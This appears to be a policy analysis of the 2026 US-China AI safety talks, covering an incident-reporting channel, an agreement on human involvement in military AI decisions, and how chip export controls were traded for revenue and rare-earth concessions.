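The United States and China agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable, which would be useful even without an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two main risks to discuss. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a column published during the summit, describes a conversation in Beijing about the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Chinese side replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans often cite those agreements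 as proof that rivals can cooperate, but Chinese officials may associate them with the Soviet collapse.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks mainly about trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the trade consultations had included the AI dialogue, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

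At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

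This was less than some American advocates had wanted. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress had urged officials to use the September dialogue to discuss slowing AI development, define urgent safety concerns and share research. The announcements do not mention a slowdown.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the channel was still mostly an idea. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government could decide that an embarrassing incident of its own was too minor to report.

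Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and talked about superintelligence without defining it. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

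The next day Bessent announced the most specific result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement more narrowly, as covering major military action, and notes that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only that an officer switched the system on. Neither country can easily check what the other's weapons do, so for now the agreement is a statement of intent.

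It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. In September the White House promised another exchange by November, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November for the next round. On 17 November the talks were still due. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have counted as the promised exchange, but it was not a working session where officials could compare test methods or settle the details of the incident channel.

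### Were access restrictions on the table?

There is no public evidence that the two governments negotiated over access to American models. The September announcements do not mention model access or chips, and the Chinese commerce ministry's summary of the trade talks lists tariffs, investment and new trade bodies but not export controls. Officials may have raised restrictions in private, since the same people were handling both trade and AI.

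Chips came up around the summits, but as a trade issue. After the May meeting, The Washington Times published an opinion article about a possible breakthrough on Nvidia's sales to China, which policies in both countries had held up. Nothing suggests that Washington asked for limits on Chinese AI development in return.

Washington has previously eased export controls in return for revenue and for Chinese concessions on rare earths. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for giving the US Treasury 15 percent of the revenue. In October, Trump and Xi agreed to what *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (TBPN Digest, 2025) calls a "freeze-for-freeze". Washington suspended its affiliates rule, which had extended export restrictions to the unlisted subsidiaries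 of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its new limits on rare earths.

Trump made no concessions on chips in that truce. Six weeks later he approved sales of the H200 to China, apparently without getting anything in return (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Jake Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts".

| Date | American decision | What Washington received |
|---|---|---|
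| August 2025 | Allows some AI chip sales to resume | 15 percent of the revenue |
| October 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | A pause in China's new rare-earth limits |
| December 2025 | Approves H200 sales | Apparently nothing from China |

The October truce is the best evidence that export restrictions can have bargaining value. Each side had something the other wanted back, could reverse its own decision, and could easily see whether the other had kept its word. But the two sides were trading one export restriction for another. A slowdown in AI would be much harder to trade for, because Washington would have to check what was happening inside Chinese laboratories.

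The November talks also count against the strongest claims on both sides of the debate. Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump, even though Washington had tightened its chip controls just as the Shenzhen meeting began and Beijing had proposed limits on exports of its own best models a month earlier. But the talks have produced only commitments that require little and that neither government can yet verify, so they do not show that restrictions can win a slowdown.
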